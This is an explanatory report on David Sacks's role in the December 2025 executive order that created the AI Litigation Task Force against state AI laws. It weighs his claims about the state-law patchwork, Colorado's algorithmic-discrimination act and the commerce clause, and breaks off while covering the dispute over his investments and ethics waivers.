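# David Sacks's role in the executive order that created the AI Litigation Task Force

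## Sacks's White House post and his case against state AI laws

David Sacks is an American technology investor who served in the second Trump administration as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a title the press shortened to "AI and crypto czar". On 11 December 2025 he watched President Trump sign Executive Order 14365 in the Oval Office. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit that would sue states over their AI laws. It also required Sacks to help write a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. By then he had been arguing for such a law for months on a podcast, on television and on X.

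Sacks made his name as chief operating officer of PayPal. He then founded Yammer, a workplace social network that Microsoft bought in 2012, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He is also one of four hosts of *All-In*, a podcast about technology, markets and politics. He kept appearing on it while in office, so its episodes contain his case against state AI laws at length and in his own words. Trump announced his appointment as White House AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that the position was new and described Sacks as one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley fundraisers, who had hosted an event for him in San Francisco that June.

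Sacks took the job as a special government employee, a temporary federal official, paid or unpaid, whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 12 months. The status lets people advise the government without giving up their outside careers. As Lai and Lowenkron noted, Sacks did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. Conflict-of-interest rules still required him to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings unless the White House gave him a written waiver, and the waivers he received became a separate dispute.

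Sacks wanted preemption, the rule under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The overriding law has to come from Congress, or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. An executive order only instructs the executive branch. Such orders "cannot require or forbid states to do anything", as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) wrote. States could therefore keep enforcing each of their AI laws until a court blocked it. Mondaq's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations* makes the same point for companies hoping for immediate relief. The administration could sue states and use federal grants to put pressure on them, but it needed Congress for preemption, and Congress had already refused twice in 2025. The Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in July, and Republican leaders left preemption out of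 the annual defence bill in early December.

### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Sanders and Schneier (2025) recalled in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that this alarmed opponents because Congress seemed unable to act on AI itself and was proposing to stop the states from acting too. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

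Sacks discussed the defeat that autumn, according to Speak AI's machine-made transcript of the episode, *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. He called the moratorium well intentioned and did not describe any role of his own in the fight for it. He attributed the loss partly to Republican anger at the big technology companies, which he said had censored conservatives during the pandemic and before, and which many Republicans did not want to appear to help. Sacks thought the anger was justified but that opposing the moratorium was a mistake, because the real winners were Democratic governors such as Gavin Newsom of California and Jared Polis of Colorado, who were signing the AI laws. MeriTalk, a trade publication covering government technology, also reported these remarks, including his prediction that "more Republicans will come on board" once they saw what blue states were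 doing.

Sacks was addressing a party that distrusted his industry, which probably explains why he said so much about ideology when making a case about compliance costs.

### The patchwork

At the signing, Sacks said, "We have over 1,000 bills going through state legislatures to regulate AI" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). He said that over 100 had passed and 25% were in California, New York and Illinois, leaving "50 states running in 50 different directions".

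He made the argument more carefully on *All-In*, using the example of California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. He said the law's red tape "wouldn't be so bad" on its own, but he objected to having 50 such laws, each with a different form, deadline and agency, which he called "a trap for startups". The European Union, he said, had at least tried to settle on one authority. He also expected more AI laws to follow, because SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, belonged to a group of legislators with 17 more AI bills. On Bloomberg TV the day after the signing, he again said the burden fell on "small companies and startups", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

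Sacks's figures are about right. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for corporate clients, counts 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which states had enacted 136 by late November. The 25% figure is also consistent with MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which lists 271 major state actions on AI over the years, including regulations and executive orders. California (38), Illinois (15) and New York (15) account for 68 of them, almost exactly a quarter. Sacks left out Texas, which has 16, more than either Illinois or New York.

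The phrase "to regulate AI" is misleading because MultiState's definition includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and laws meant to help the industry. Of the 136 enacted laws, 110 put no mandate on any private developer or user of AI. Sixty-five of those deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them, and another 19 bind only government bodies. The other 26 of the 136 place duties on private companies, but MultiState classes only five of them as broad. The rest are narrower rules, such as that a health insurer may not let an algorithm be the sole basis for refusing treatment, or that a food delivery app must let customers reach a human being. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives slightly higher year-end totals of 144 laws, 28 of them with private-sector mandates.

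The picture is less lopsided for bills than for laws. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, drew on the National Conference of State Legislatures' list of 1,033 bills. Its chart of obligations covers 980 bills, of which 295 (30.1%) would have put some duty on industry. That is a lot for a company's lawyers to track, even if most of them fail. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, applies a stricter test. It estimates that about 40% of the bills are not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered to the development of the most advanced models.

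People on Sacks's side have conceded much of this. Dean Ball, who worked on AI in Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy, put the number of substantive regulatory bills at a few dozen, according to Consumer Federation of America (2025). In *Who Regulates AI?*, a discussion hosted by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had supported the moratorium, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said "the vast majority of those bills are narrow" and aimed at local concerns.

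The critics' numbers partly support Sacks. Of MultiState's 26 laws, 11 come from California, New York and Illinois, including eight from California alone. A company in 2025 therefore faced one very active large state and scattered narrow rules elsewhere. That doesn't match his complaint about 50 directions, but it is close to another, that California has "the most market power and nexus to AI development" and can set terms for everyone. Car makers faced the same problem with California's emission standards, an example he and his co-hosts argued over at length.

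The start-up half of Sacks's argument is weaker, at least for SB 53, the law he chose to illustrate it. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that one of his co-hosts read out on the same episode. Sacks also didn't show that the state laws conflict. In a post on X he wrote of "50 different regulatory regimes, often in contradiction with each other", but Adler had already asked critics to name such contradictions directly instead of implying them by counting bills. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, Jared Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33, in 12 states, that regulated developers or business users. He thought that red and blue states were converging on similar concerns, but accepted that a well-drafted federal law could sensibly preempt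 some of their laws.

### "Woke AI" and the Colorado act

Sacks uses "woke AI" to mean models altered to serve diversity or anti-discrimination aims. His usual example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew historical figures as ethnically diverse. In the X post, which MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes at length, he blamed "ideological meddling" for its "black George Washington". Google did this on its own, not because of a state law, some months before Colorado passed the law that Sacks presented as the coming threat.

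That law was Senate Bill 24-205, which Polis signed in May 2024 and which Colorado has since repealed. On *All-In* Sacks described a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" under which a mortgage officer could use only race-neutral criteria, such as a credit rating, and still break the law if the results had a disparate impact, meaning they fell harder on one protected group. He said the developer of the AI model could be liable too, even though the model's answer was truthful. The only way he saw to comply was to "build in a new DEI layer" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that would stop a model from giving such answers.

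The text, in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), is narrower than this. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one with a serious effect on whether a Colorado resident got something or on what terms. The act listed eight areas:

- education
- employment
- financial and lending services
- essential government services
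- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

The act did not cover a general chatbot that answered questions if no such decision depended on it and its usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as use of an AI system that results in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact". On the natural reading, a gap between groups counted only if anti-discrimination law already forbade it. Sacks included the word "unlawful" when he paraphrased the definition on *All-In*, but by mid-December he had dropped it, telling viewers of Larry Kudlow's programme that if a model creates a disparate impact on a protected group, "then that is illegal". Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* includes the remark and reports that he also asked how developers are supposed to know every way in which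 people will use their models. But the statute required developers to take reasonable care only against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems.

It helps to run his mortgage example through the act. Suppose a software company sells a bank a tool that scores applicants on credit history and savings, and the bank relies on the score. Lending is on the list and the score is a substantial factor, so the act applies. The software company, as developer, has to give the bank documentation covering:

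- the kinds of data it used to train the tool
- the tool's known limits
- how it tested for discrimination
- what it did to reduce the risk

It must also post a public summary of such systems. If it learns that the tool has probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other customers. The bank, as deployer, needs a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. It must tell applicants beforehand that it is using AI, and give those it turns down the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal.

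Suppose the bank approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of black applicants (invented figures). The Fair Housing Act, a federal law that covers mortgages, already reaches disparate impact, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, but a lender can defend itself by showing that its criteria serve a valid business purpose. If the credit criteria pass that test, the gap is lawful and so is not algorithmic discrimination under Colorado's definition. If they fail, the bank was already violating the Fair Housing Act before Colorado passed its law.

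None of the developer's duties required it to change a model's outputs. Sacks's "DEI layer" is a prediction about incentives, and it has some force. A vendor that finds a gap and fears the attorney general, who according to the National Law Review had sole power to enforce the act, may well decide that adjusting the scores is the easiest way to protect itself. Sacks was also right that the act covered the maker of the tool as well as the business making the decision, which was the main thing new about it. One clause does read a little like what he feared, because it said that using a system solely to widen an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as discrimination. But the clause allowed that practice without requiring it. Sacks also treated a lending score adjusted for legal safety and a chatbot that misdraws George Washington as the same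 problem, though they are very different.

Others disliked the law too. Polis signed it "with reservations", as JD Supra's *Colorado SB 24-205* reported, and later said he would prefer a federal framework. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, so it had not taken effect when Sacks was attacking it. MultiState found that no state enacted a comparable law in 2025. Virginia came closest, but its Republican governor vetoed the bill.

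### Interstate commerce

Some Republicans objected to preemption on states' rights grounds. Florida governor Ron DeSantis wanted his state to keep the power to regulate AI, and Sacks wrote his X post of 8 December 2025 partly in reply to such concerns. He described a model "developed in state A, trained in state B, inferenced in state C" (inference means running a finished model to produce answers) and then delivered over national networks. He wrote that this was "clearly interstate commerce" and that the Framers had meant to reserve such activity for the federal government. On *All-In*, he had made an economic argument that the commerce clause exists to create a "seamless national market economy". He said an American start-up that wins its home market is most of the way to winning the world market, while a Dutch one still has to learn the rules of some 30 countries.

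Frazier makes a more lawyerly version of the same argument in the a16z discussion. In Frazier's view, states may decide how doctors or schools in their territory use AI, much as they set speed limits. But a state that dictates how developers build the model is doing something like redesigning the engine for the whole country, which is a job for Congress. Frazier points to the 1780s, when the states' separate trade policies under the Articles of Confederation nearly broke up the union and led the founders to give the national government power over commerce.

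Sacks's argument that Congress *may* pass a national AI law is sound, and few of his opponents dispute it. But he overstates what the Constitution says when he uses the word "reserve". States routinely regulate goods and services that cross their borders, and they may do so until Congress overrides them. Without a federal statute that does this, a lawsuit against a state has to rely on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down some state economic laws even where Congress hasn't legislated. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, set out the doctrine nine days before Trump signed the order.

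The leading recent case went against that approach. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let stand a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from farms elsewhere, whose owners would bear the cost. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion generally lets a state law stand unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses to favour local ones. LawAI therefore called the commerce clause argument "legally meritless", at least against the state laws named in an earlier draft of the order. *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order*, from the intellectual property law firm MBHB, more mildly predicted an "uphill battle". Such discrimination is hard to find in Colorado's act, which applied to anyone doing business in the state,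 wherever they were based, or in California's SB 53, which falls most heavily on companies headquartered in California.

State AI laws can also be challenged under the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. As the Yale Journal on Regulation explains, it allows courts to strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Most of the justices in the pork case preserved that test. It suits Sacks's patchwork argument better than the discrimination rule does, but it requires judges to weigh evidence of a given law's burdens and benefits, and a16z's *The Evidence Gap*, written by people who want these challenges to succeed, acknowledges that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". A count of a thousand bills, most of which never became law, would not supply that evidence.

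## From leaked draft to signed order, November and December 2025

The administration planned to take the commerce clause argument to court anyway. On 19 November 2025 reporters obtained a six-page draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft already provided for the AI Litigation Task Force and listed interference with interstate commerce as the first ground for the task force's lawsuits. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published the full text and noted that this ground closely resembled an argument a16z had made in September.

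Trump had posted a demand the night before for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Duball notes in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that he had made no direct public statement during the summer fight over the moratorium. The post was aimed at Congress, where a second attempt to preempt state laws was under way. Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cites people familiar with the discussions who said that Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading a drive to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Members often try to attach measures that would struggle on their own to that bill, because Congress treats it as one it has to pass.

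Trump was due to sign the draft order on Friday 21 November, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, but he didn't. Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025) cites two sources who said that day that the White House had put it on hold. An alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), mentions reports that the White House was waiting for Congress to finish with the defence bill, while Nguyen attributes the delay to the backlash. Both explanations could be true, since the bill needed Democratic votes and the draft had infuriated Democrats.

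The attempt to put preemption in the defence bill also failed. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said states had to take the lead because Washington had failed to legislate. The leak probably made agreement harder. Nguyen, in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*, reports that the draft, which leaked during the negotiations, came across as an aggressive attempt to concentrate power under Sacks. In early December Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill, and Scalise promised to "look for other places" for it, according to The New Republic.

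That left the executive order, and on Monday 8 December Trump announced that he would sign it that week, warning that AI would be "destroyed in its infancy" if all 50 states wrote their own rules, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025). He signed it on Thursday 11 December with Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. Trump told the room that AI companies needed "a central source of approval", but the order does not create one.

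### Opponents and supporters

Some of the strongest objections came from Trump's own side. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had used his programme *War Room* to help defeat the moratorium that summer, and he used it to oppose the draft order as well. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that populist conservatives sent the White House two alternative drafts in the week of the signing, without success. Bannon told Axios in a text message that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and now "completely misleads the President on preemption".

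Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas argued that states had to protect consumers while there were no federal rules. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reports that they and the conservative activist Mike Davis called preemption a bailout for Big Tech. Some Republicans in Congress also worried about their states' broadband grants, which the draft put at risk.

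Democrats almost unanimously opposed the order. New York Governor Kathy Hochul accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations" from basic safety duties. Senator Brian Schatz announced a bill to repeal the order within hours of the signing, and California's Scott Wiener promised to fight the administration in court, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Support came mainly from companies and investors. Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes the order as the culmination of months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and a16z. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had warned that state laws could hurt the United States in its competition with China. Trump said he had consulted many technology executives and indicated that Apple's Tim Cook was one of them.

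But the industry disagreed on tactics. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group critical of the administration's approach, told Nguyen that experienced lobbyists at Google and Microsoft knew what was politically possible, whereas Sacks and Marc Andreessen of a16z would not compromise. Even some supporters of preemption spent early December looking for someone to talk Trump out of such an abrupt version, and their best hope was Susie Wiles, his chief of staff.

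### How the text changed

In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock (2025) compared the two versions and found them virtually identical in substance. Most of the edits concern tone, but a few affect Sacks directly.

| Provision | Leaked draft, 19 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Federal disclosure standard | The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opens a proceeding in consultation with Sacks | The same |
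| Sacks's co-author on the legislative recommendation | Director of the White House Office of Legislative Affairs | Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser |
| California's SB 53 | Criticised as "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" | No mention |
| "Over 1,000 AI bills" | Included | Absent; a new line about the burden on start-ups |
| Conditions on discretionary grants | Agencies review their own programmes | Agencies do so in consultation with Sacks |
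| Topics the recommendation must leave to the states | None | Child safety; data centres and computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms; state governments' own purchase and use of AI; "other topics as shall be determined" |

Early coverage overstated Sacks's formal role in the draft. Transformer's summary said that he and Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, would open the disclosure proceeding together, but the draft gave that job to Carr alone. Nguyen wrote that every agency carrying out the order would have to consult Sacks, but the draft's section on grants did not mention him. The signed version added him to that section, so his formal role was slightly larger after three weeks of complaints about his influence.

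Nguyen also reported that the draft left out the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House office that normally coordinates this kind of work. Kratsios, who runs that office, was already in the draft under his other title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, but he became Sacks's co-author only in December.

Bullock thought that removing the SB 53 passage lowered the chance of federal action against that law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The final order also omits the bill count, although Sacks still used it at the signing.

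### What the order empowered Sacks to do

The signed order, published in the Federal Register (2025), names the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto in six places. In five of them, other officials must consult him but are free to reject his advice.

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create the task force, whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force had to consult Sacks, Kratsios, the White House counsel and the president's economic policy adviser "from time to time" about which state laws to challenge. The attorney general decided whom to sue, and the permitted grounds included anything "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Sacks could suggest targets but had no authority to file or stop a case.

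Section 4 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, after consulting the same four advisers. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The order uses the list both to refer laws to the task force and to decide which states risk losing money, so advice on the list could matter more than advice about a particular lawsuit.

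Section 5 deals with federal funding for states. Subsection (a) covers the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for internet access. As far as federal law allows, states on the Commerce Department's list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, meaning BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that this share exceeds $21 billion. Sacks has no part in this subsection, but the White House rewrote subsection (b) to include him. It requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants with him and determine whether it can withhold them from states that pass or enforce AI laws the order opposes.

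Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to change what states do, particularly smaller conservative states that need the money. He doubts that Sacks, "one man, and a very busy man at that", had the staff to check every agency's grants, but he thinks the consultation might make agencies a little more willing to withhold funds.

Sacks is also the only White House official the chairmen of the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must consult. Section 6 requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding, within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Section 7 requires the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs.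 The theory is that a company complying with such a state law would be deceiving its customers. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told Duball that he knew of no precedent for ordering a policy statement of this kind.

Only section 8 requires Sacks to write anything. He and Kratsios must jointly prepare a recommendation to Congress for a preemptive federal law. The section sets no deadline, and Bullock thought Congress was unlikely to enact the recommended law.

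These powers are modest for a man critics called the gatekeeper of American AI policy, but an adviser whom the president listens to can have influence without the power to sue. Nguyen reports that Washington insiders saw Sacks as Trump's closest link to the heads of the big technology companies, and an agency head who received his advice would have had that in mind.

### The four Cs and the promise on child safety

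Sacks's X post of 8 December, the one with his interstate commerce argument, was headed "One Rulebook for AI". He began it by denying that preemption was an "AI amnesty" (Bannon's phrase) or a moratorium, and called it a question of jurisdiction. He then took up four worries, which he called the four Cs:

- **Child safety:** preemption would not apply to state child safety laws.
- **Communities:** no town would have to host a data centre it didn't want.
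- **Creators:** copyright is already a federal matter and would stay one.
- **Censorship:** the federal government could protect conservatives from biased AI better than red states could.

He added a fifth, competitiveness, by which he meant staying ahead of China.

Sacks based the child safety assurance on an exception for "generally applicable" state laws. That phrase has no settled meaning in this context, according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025). At a minimum, it describes a law that does not single out AI. An old statute against child abuse images would qualify, but a new law written for AI chatbots that talk to teenagers probably would not. Many states were preparing to pass such chatbot laws.

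At the signing three days later, he made the promise without that limit. He said the administration would push back on the most excessive state laws but not all of them: "for example, kids safety, we're going to protect".

The order does not guarantee this. Its exemption for "child safety protections" is in section 8(b), which restricts only what Sacks and Kratsios may propose to Congress. Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no such exemption. Without breaching the order, the task force could therefore sue over a state's child safety law, and agencies could try to withhold grants because of one.

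Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, accused Sacks of exploiting the difference. In *Tomorrow's Mess*, a blog post that the National Education Policy Center reposted, Mock wrote that his conversations with governors' offices suggested Sacks had been "deliberately pushing misinformation" on the point, particularly to Republican governors. The evidence for this serious charge is thin, because Mock named no office, quoted nothing Sacks had told one, and hedged the accusation with "seems". He also overstated Sacks's authority when he wrote that the choice of laws was up to Sacks's "whims". But Mock's reading of section 8 is right, and Sacks's public remarks at the signing were misleading in the same way, whether or not Sacks intended it.

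Pfefferkorn offers a kinder reading in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*. She accepts that section 8(b) formally covers only the recommendation, but she expected officials to treat it as a guide to the whole order. Dozens of states have banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM). Those bans mostly punish the people who make or share the images, so they place little burden on AI developers and do not conflict with the order's policy. Suing a state over one would also be politically disastrous. The officials carrying out the order had limited time, which gave them good reason to drop the exempt topics and concentrate on broad laws like those of Colorado and California. She predicted that they would show the same restraint toward state laws on chatbots and children. Her reading is more persuasive because she opposes the order, which she calls "very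 bad".

Her argument is strongest for abuse images. Bullock worries about laws less directly concerned with child safety, because a legislature can add child safety provisions to almost any AI law, including the kind the White House most disliked.

A Republican's bill in Utah, HB 286, soon raised this problem. It would have required large AI developers to publish child safety plans, protect whistleblowers and explain how they handle cybersecurity threats. On 15 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah lawmakers a one-line memo calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", according to Mintz's *White House Opposes Utah AI Transparency Bill Amid Broader Federal Preemption Push* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called the memo proof that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way".

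The memo came from a different office, and Carson offered no evidence that Sacks wrote or ordered it. The bill also covered more than children. The memo was neither a lawsuit nor a threat to withhold grants, so it does not contradict Pfefferkorn's prediction about enforcement. But she had also expected states to be able to legislate on children and chatbots without angering the White House, and Sacks had told Republicans much the same. About two months later, that assurance no longer held for a Republican legislator in Utah.

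### Who drove the order

Bloomberg's report on the signing calls the order "championed by" Sacks, without giving a source for the phrase. Its earlier story, based on unnamed people, says he led the campaign in Congress, which does not establish that he wrote the order. According to a summary seen by Axios, the draft involved Sacks in most of the work it assigned to agencies. Nguyen's main source, an unnamed technology policy adviser close to the White House, thought "power grab" was too strong and called the draft "a consolidation" of Sacks's power. The adviser was judging the draft's effect on Sacks's power, and neither Bloomberg nor Nguyen identified who wrote it.

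Bannon's claim that Sacks misled the president on preemption also implies that Sacks was the one persuading him. But Bannon was fighting the order while trying to stay on good terms with Trump, so it suited him to blame an adviser. His phrase "face-planted twice" also gives Sacks a leading role in the July defeat, a role Sacks did not claim when he discussed the defeat on his podcast.

The wording of the two texts is better evidence. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the AI company Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state regulation. (Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit oneself and hurt competitors.) The leaked draft attributed the California and Colorado laws to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Whoever wrote that line had very likely read Sacks or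 talked to him. The signed order dropped the line but added a request that "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded". These are the four Cs that Sacks had published three days earlier.

Sacks may have taken the list from a text that colleagues had already agreed on, and Trump's post of 18 November had promised to protect children and prevent censorship. The legal theory seems to come more from a16z than from him. Trump also wanted an order of some kind, and his public statements led Nguyen to think one was inevitable. So Sacks very likely shaped the order and was its most visible advocate, but the evidence doesn't establish that he wrote it or that it would not have happened without him.

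In a Bloomberg interview the day after the signing, Sacks called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" but was unsure whether the administration would go after California or New York, which suggests that he would not be choosing the defendants.

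## The New York Times report on his investments and the dispute over it

Sacks also had to defend his finances between the leak of the draft order and its signing. On 30 November 2025, The New York Times published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, an article by five reporters which concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government work.

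The reporters compared his public ethics filings with how the companies he had invested in advertised themselves. They also interviewed people, most of them unnamed, who knew about White House discussions, and read a sponsorship proposal for an event linked to *All-In*.

### How the Times reached its numbers

The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held directly or through Craft Ventures, and found that at least 449 had ties to AI. The White House had labelled 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The Times included the 438 because they promoted themselves as AI enterprises, offered AI services or had AI in their names, as 41 did. The filings list Palantir, for instance, as "software as a service", although its website advertises AI-powered automation.

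That test is loose, since many ordinary software companies had some AI feature to advertise by late 2025. The White House's labels are too strict. The White House wrote that many of the software companies made no material use of AI in their core business, though it conceded that many of them probably would in future. CrewAI, one of the 438, presumably already used AI in its core business.

More importantly, the filings, which rely on what Sacks himself reported, omit the value of the AI and crypto stakes he kept and the dates on which he sold the others. The figure of 449 therefore counts companies, some of which may be worth almost nothing to him. The reporters acknowledged that these omissions made it hard to tell whether he had profited from his government service. Their headline goes further, stating without qualification that he "Is Benefiting Himself".

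Most of the article is about other policies. Sacks helped loosen limits on chip exports, negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and argued for letting Nvidia sell to China, which Trump approved in July. He also promoted the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a price of one dollar), while Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers. *All-In* asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to events around a July AI summit with Trump. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, intervened to stop the podcast from being the sole host. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that *All-In* lost money on the summit and that the private reception in the proposal never took place.

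The article does not mention state AI laws, although the draft order had leaked 11 days earlier. The reporters wrote only in general terms that Sacks pushed to remove government obstacles facing AI companies, and their example was chip sales. An NPR story two weeks later, Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), discussed both his investments and the December order but did not identify a holding that the order would help.

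### The conflict-of-interest rule and his waivers

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from working on certain matters in which they have a financial stake. Under the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' standard wording for ethics agreements, an official may not participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that he knows will directly and predictably affect his financial interests. Federal ethics regulations define a particular matter as one focused on specific people or companies, or on a distinct group such as a single industry. The rule does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people.

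The statute allows the White House to grant a waiver that lets an official take part despite a conflict of interest. The official must disclose the interest, and the White House must find in writing that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. NOTUS, a news outlet, counted only five officials, including Sacks, who had received a waiver in Trump's second term.

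David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed Sacks's crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. This allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry, but the waiver did not cover matters involving a single company.

Warrington wrote that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, including at least $85 million of Sacks's own. The Daily Hodl (2025) lists a crypto index fund and shares in Coinbase and Robinhood among the sales. Sacks had also begun selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds, in case those funds bought crypto companies later. He and Craft kept shares in several private crypto companies that they could not easily sell. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin,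 Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) lists the two main ones as BitGo, at about 2.5% of his total assets, and Lightning Labs, at 1.1%.

The White House reasoned that these private holdings were too small to influence him because they came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted this passage in a letter of 5 May to the Office of Government Ethics and asked what the assets were worth in total (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The total matters because 3.8% of $1 billion, for example, is $38 million. Craft still held its BitGo stake when the GENIUS Act passed in July and exited in 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of industry influence in government.

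The AI waiver is longer, at 39 pages, and covers many more companies. According to the Times, the White House wrote that Sacks and Craft were selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios (2025) described the companies whose stakes he was selling as developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and "hyperscalers", the biggest operators of data centres. He kept the 11 stakes labelled as AI interests and his stakes in the hundreds of software and hardware companies. The White House again judged the remaining holdings not substantial enough to matter, and said he had sold or begun to sell over 99% of those that could raise a concern.

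That percentage and the Times's figure of 449 can both be right. The White House counted only holdings it thought might pose a problem, and presumably left out most of the companies it had labelled as software.

### Sacks's reply

Sacks responded on X the day the article appeared. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reports his claim that the Times assigned five reporters over the summer to find a conflict of interest. He said that for five months, he and his team "debunked in detail" each accusation, and the reporters then moved on to another. He called the article a "nothing burger" and said it strung together anecdotes that did not support the headline.

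He also posted a letter from Clare Locke, a law firm specialising in defamation that he had hired while the reporters were still at work. The lawyers made several points:

- Sacks had filed the required disclosures, received ethics letters on both AI and crypto, and taken every step the Office of Government Ethics thought necessary.
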